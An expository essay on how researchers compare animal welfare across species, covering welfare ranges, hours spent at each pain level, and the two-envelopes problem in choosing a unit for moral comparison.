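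Evidence other than behaviour may help. Behaviour depends heavily on an animal's upbringing, so when two animals behave differently, Browning leans towards assuming that they feel alike and show it differently. The link between feeling and heart rate probably varies less between animals, so a difference in heart rate is better evidence of a difference in feeling. We can also check whether several measures agree. If Paddy's calls, heart rate and hormones all change more than Sneezy's, Paddy may well feel more. But Browning acknowledges that a single brain signal might drive all three, in which case their agreement would add little evidence.

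These methods work best for animals of the same or closely related species, which have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history. Even among farm mammals, tethering lowers the level of certain stress hormones in bulls but raises it in pigs, and this doesn't mean that bulls like being tied up. Browning thinks we aren't justified in assuming that the lion and the lungfish can feel equally strongly or that they show their feelings in the same way.

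### From traits to a welfare range

Charities and governments have to choose between species anyway. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023), a paper by researchers from Rethink Priorities and several other institutions, asks whether docking a piglet's tail is worse than trimming a hen's beak. It proposes estimating each species' *welfare range*, the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have at a given time.

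Researchers can often judge how bad a procedure is by the standards of one species, and welfare ranges let them compare those judgements across species. Suppose that tail docking takes a piglet 40 per cent of the way from a neutral state to the worst a pig can feel, while beak trimming takes a hen 60 per cent of the way to the worst a hen can feel. If a pig's welfare range is half of a human's and a hen's is a third, with the neutral point in the middle of each range, both procedures are a fifth as bad as the worst human state, although the hen is closer to her own limit.

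The proposed method has five steps:

1. Choose a theory of welfare. The paper assumes hedonism, on which only good and bad experiences matter.
2. List measurable traits that might be evidence of how good or bad an animal can feel. They include mental abilities, emotional behaviour and features of the brain.
3. Ask a panel of experts how much weight each trait deserves.
4. Search the scientific literature for evidence that each species has each trait, and score the quality of that evidence.
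5. Run a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer draws at random, in line with the evidence, which traits an animal has, and adds up their weights. Thousands of runs give a spread of possible welfare ranges relative to a reference species.

For its own estimates, Rethink Priorities combined several models of how the evidence relates to welfare, because nobody knows which model is right. It also had to account separately for the chance that an animal feels nothing.

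As a simplified example of how the mixing works, suppose that a chicken's welfare range is 0.6 of a human's under one model, because chickens have 60 per cent of the listed traits. It is 0.3 under a second, because chickens can tell apart fewer levels of pain, and 1/390 under a third, because they have fewer neurons. If we trust the models equally, the average is about 0.30, and with a 90 per cent chance that chickens feel, the expected range is 0.27. If we instead give the neuron model 80 per cent of the weight and the other two 10 per cent each, the expected range is only 0.08, less than a third as large, although the chickens' traits are the same.

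The table gives the estimates that Rethink Priorities published in 2023 for four kinds of animal, in rounded figures. The human range is 1.

| Animal | Middle estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.52 | 0.005 to 1.03 |
| Chicken | 0.33 | 0.002 to 0.87 |
| Honeybee | 0.07 | 0 to 0.46 |
| Shrimp | 0.03 | 0 to 1.15 |

The intervals matter more than the middle estimates. The top of the chicken's interval is more than 400 times the bottom, and the shrimp's runs from zero to slightly above a human's welfare range. Quoting only the middle estimate for a chicken, a third of a human's welfare range, makes it sound far more precise than it is.

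The choice of traits also has a large effect. Many are signs of intelligence or flexible behaviour, and Browning sees no strong reason to think that cognitive complexity goes with a greater capacity for welfare. There is also no obvious way to test whether a trait is a good guide. To check whether animals with better memories feel more intensely, we would already need a way to compare how intensely they feel.

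Adding up traits also makes extremely small estimates unlikely. If a bee has 10 per cent of the traits and all traits count equally, it gets 10 per cent of the human range, and no plausible count would give it a millionth. The low end of an estimate therefore depends mainly on whether the mixture includes other kinds of model, such as neuron counts.

The same trait may also be better evidence of feeling in some animals than in others. Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, gives the example of play, which may be stronger evidence in a chicken than in a fruit fly. The project ignored such differences to keep the work manageable. Shiller advises caution about its results for species very distant from us and would not simply extend the method to artificial systems.

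### Hours of pain as a unit

Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton describe how the Welfare Footprint Project measures animal pain without expressing it as a fraction of a human's. The project sorts pain into four levels (Annoying, Hurtful, Disabling and Excruciating) and counts the hours an animal spends at each. Excruciating pain is unbearable even for a few seconds. The levels describe how bad a pain is and how it affects the animal, not how close it comes to that animal's own maximum, so some species may never reach the highest level.

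If the levels mean the same thing in every species, we can compare an hour of Disabling pain in a hen with an hour of Disabling pain in a fish without estimating either animal's welfare range. But researchers judge the level partly from behaviour, so they have to assume, as with the otters, that similar reactions mean similar feelings. "Disabling" could refer to different intensities in different species, as "very strong" does for people who taste differently.

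Adding the four levels together is also difficult because nobody knows how many hours of Hurtful pain are as bad as an hour of Disabling pain. Schuck-Paim and colleagues looked for an answer in studies of people. In one, women who were in labour or had recently given birth preferred two hours of pain at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and 18 hours at 1 to two hours at 9. A pain rated 10 was therefore more than twice as bad as one rated 5, and a pain rated 9 was more than nine times as bad as one rated 1.

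In another study, patients judged pain on a scale with numbered categories, from "just noticeable" (2) to "excruciating" (8). The intensity they perceived was roughly proportional to the category number raised to a power, which was 2.99 for pain after surgery and 2.14 for cancer pain. For pain after surgery, excruciating was therefore about 63 times as intense as just noticeable, and for cancer pain it was about 19 times as intense. In experiments with heat, the ratio between the worst and mildest pains has ranged from 4,000 to 25,000. These figures come from different kinds of pain and different methods, and they disagree widely even though all the subjects were human.

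Uncertainty about how much worse one level of pain is than another can greatly change the total. Schuck-Paim and colleagues imagine an animal that spends ten minutes at each level. If Excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as Disabling pain, the animal's total pain equals between 1.8 and 167 hours of Disabling pain. Across that range, more than 90 per cent of the total comes from the ten minutes of Excruciating pain. The ratios between levels might also differ between insects, fish, cows and humans.

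For this reason, they prefer to report the hours at each level separately. If one farming system causes more hours of pain at every level than another, it is worse whatever the ratios between levels are. In other cases, we can work out which ratio would change the decision. Suppose one kind of cage causes 100 hours of Hurtful pain and one hour of Disabling pain, while another causes 20 hours of Hurtful pain and three of Disabling pain. The second cage is worse only if an hour of Disabling pain is as bad as more than 40 hours of Hurtful pain. Schuck-Paim and colleagues consider ratios between 5 and 100, a range that includes values on both sides of 40, so the choice remains open.

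### Ten chickens or one human

Anyone who uses a range of estimates has to decide how to average them, and this creates a problem. Suppose a chicken's pain is equally likely to matter 0.01 times as much as a similar human pain or just as much. We can spare either one human or ten chickens from that pain.

| What we hold fixed | Worth of the other pain if the chicken's is a hundredth of the human's | Worth of the other pain if they are equal | Average |
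|---|---|---|---|
| The human's pain is worth 1 | Chicken: 0.01 | Chicken: 1 | Chicken: 0.505 |
| The chicken's pain is worth 1 | Human: 100 | Human: 1 | Human: 50.5 |

If we hold the value of the human's pain fixed, ten chickens are worth 5.05 humans, so we should help the chickens. If we hold the value of the chicken's pain fixed instead, the human is worth 50.5 chickens, so we should help the human. A chicken is then worth about 0.02 of a human rather than 0.505, even though our information about chickens is the same in both calculations.

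The result changes because the choice of unit affects how much is at stake in each case. When we fix the chicken's pain, we treat the human's as a hundred times worse in the case where the two differ than in the case where they are equal, so the case that favours the human dominates the average. When we fix the human's pain, the case that favours the chickens dominates.

The problem resembles a puzzle about two envelopes of money, one containing twice as much as the other. You pick one at random. If yours contains *x*, the other seems equally likely to contain ½*x* or 2*x*, which averages 1.25*x*, so you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same argument to switch back. The mistake is to let *x* stand for different amounts. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, switching gains £10 when *x* is 10 and loses £10 when *x* is 20, so on average it makes no difference.

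### When the uncertainty is about facts and when it is about values

In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, published on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik explains when this kind of puzzle has a solution. He imagines a choice between sparing one human from pain and sparing two elephants, and supposes for the example that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. There is a 50 per cent chance that all animals count equally, which makes helping the elephants twice as good as helping the human, and a 50 per cent chance that animals count in proportion to their neurons, which makes it half as good. Helping the elephants is worth 1.25 times as much as helping the human when measured in human units, but helping the human is worth 1.25 times as much when measured in elephant units.

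Tomasik thinks this is easy to resolve if we are uncertain only about facts. Suppose we have decided that what matters is how fast certain pleasure-related neurons fire, and we have measured this in humans but not yet in elephants. Then it makes sense to fix the human rate and average over the possible rates for elephants.

He thinks there is no such solution if we are uncertain about what matters. Under one moral view, every animal counts equally, while under another, animals count by how many neurons they have. We can use either view to trade elephants against humans, but neither gives us a way to convert its units into the other's. If we multiply every number in the second view by 1,000, it still leads to the same choices, but it now dominates when we average the two. Tomasik says this is the problem of comparing satisfaction between persons "in a different guise", since he finds no common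 unit for two moral views, just as Robbins could find none for two people's satisfactions.

One way to create a common unit is to score each view's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1, much as we did with the otters. In the elephant case, helping the human and helping the elephants then both score one half. But Tomasik notes that this rule can have odd results. If you are unsure whether only your own welfare matters or all animals' welfare does, the rule will probably favor selfishness, because it is much easier to bring your own life close to its best than to do the same for every animal on Earth. He prefers to imagine a "moral parliament", in which each view controls a share of our resources and can bargain with the others.

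The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy faced the same problem when allocating its money. In 2018 Holden Karnofsky considered a 50 per cent chance that chickens count 1 per cent as much as humans and a 50 per cent chance that they count for nothing. If the value of a human is held fixed, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens is worse. If the value of a chicken is held fixed instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so helping the humans is always better.

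Karnofsky found it more intuitive to fix the human unit, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing. He suggested that the two views might be "philosophically incommensurable", meaning that they use different units that can't be converted into each other. Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money between several moral outlooks instead of spending it all on whichever scored highest in a single calculation.

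### Starting from our own pain

Michael St Jules, who writes about comparing welfare across species, argues that fixing the human unit is principled because we know how bad human pain is from feeling it. If scientists discovered that the human brain has fewer neurons than they thought, nobody's toothache would matter less. St Jules compares this to learning that ice is water. We would find out that there is more water in the world than we thought, but the water we already knew about would stay the same. Likewise, we can learn from a better theory of consciousness how much pain chickens have, but the theory doesn't change the human pain it was meant to explain.

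He adds that the chicken's pain can't serve as the fixed unit if chickens might feel nothing. If they do feel nothing, the human's pain is infinitely many times as bad as the chicken's, so any chance of this, however small, makes the average infinite or undefined.

Shiller uses a similar argument to defend Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. Every model in the project gives humans a range of 1 and uses 0 for no welfare at all. The project also assumes hedonism, so its models differ only on how well traits such as brain size indicate good and bad feeling. Tomasik thinks we can average over factual questions of this kind. Shiller remarks that someone with a migraine shouldn't feel better or worse after learning how human suffering compares with a chicken's.

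These estimates depend heavily on the choice of unit. In the simplified example with three models, if chickens feel, their estimated range is about 0.30 of the human range when the human unit is fixed, but less than 0.01 when the chicken unit is fixed.

St Jules accepts that his solution has limits. The human unit is really several units, and we can't always convert between them, because people are also unsure how to compare different human goods, such as relief from pain and getting what they want. If one good is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as the other, the same puzzle arises within a single human life. He suggests doing the calculation separately for each human reference point and then combining the results with something like a moral parliament.

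### The alien in the spacesuit

A reader of Shiller's analysis objected that an intelligent alien could reason in the same way and reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a human and an alien each have a friend in danger, and they can rescue only one of the friends. The human thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that aliens have a tenth as many neurons as humans, a 50 per cent chance that they have the same number and a 25 per cent chance that they have ten times as many. If worth is proportional to the number of neurons, the alien friend has an expected worth of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.025 humans. The alien, who is equally unsure about humans, calculates that the human friend is worth 3.025 aliens. Each concludes that they should save the other's friend, which seems absurd because their situations are the same.

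Shiller and St Jules reply that the human and the alien have different evidence. Each knows what their own species' pain is like, so they can disagree without being irrational. Another critic answers with the case of someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. This person has no reason to favour either species, so they would accept a penny to help a human instead of an alien. But they also know that once they feel pain again, they will use human pain as the fixed unit, favour the alien and pay two pennies to switch back, which leaves them certain to lose a penny. St Jules replies that nobody is really in this position, because we have always understood suffering from our own experience.

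A more careful calculation could avoid the loss, but it shows that the argument needs the chances of alien pain being stronger or weaker than yours to stay the same whatever you feel. Suppose that before feeling anything, you think human pain and alien pain each have a strength of either 1 or 10, with equal chances. If your own pain turns out to be 10, alien pain can't be stronger, and if it turns out to be 1, alien pain can't be weaker. What you feel therefore changes how strong you should expect alien pain to be compared with yours.

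The same is true of chickens. If human pain is close to the strongest pain possible, a chicken's pain is more likely to be weaker than ours. But we have no scale on which our own pain could turn out to be surprisingly strong or weak. The critic concludes that it makes no sense to ask how bad human pain is before comparing it with anything else, and that how to value humans and animals is a moral question after all. Someone who thinks pain has a real strength in every creature can reject that conclusion, but they still have to guess how likely it is that a chicken's pain is as strong as ours.

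That guess can change whether the choice favours ten chickens or one human. If a chicken's pain is worth either 0.01 or 1 times a human's, fixing the human unit favours the chickens when the chance that the two pains are equal is above one in eleven, whereas fixing the chicken unit raises that threshold to ten in eleven.
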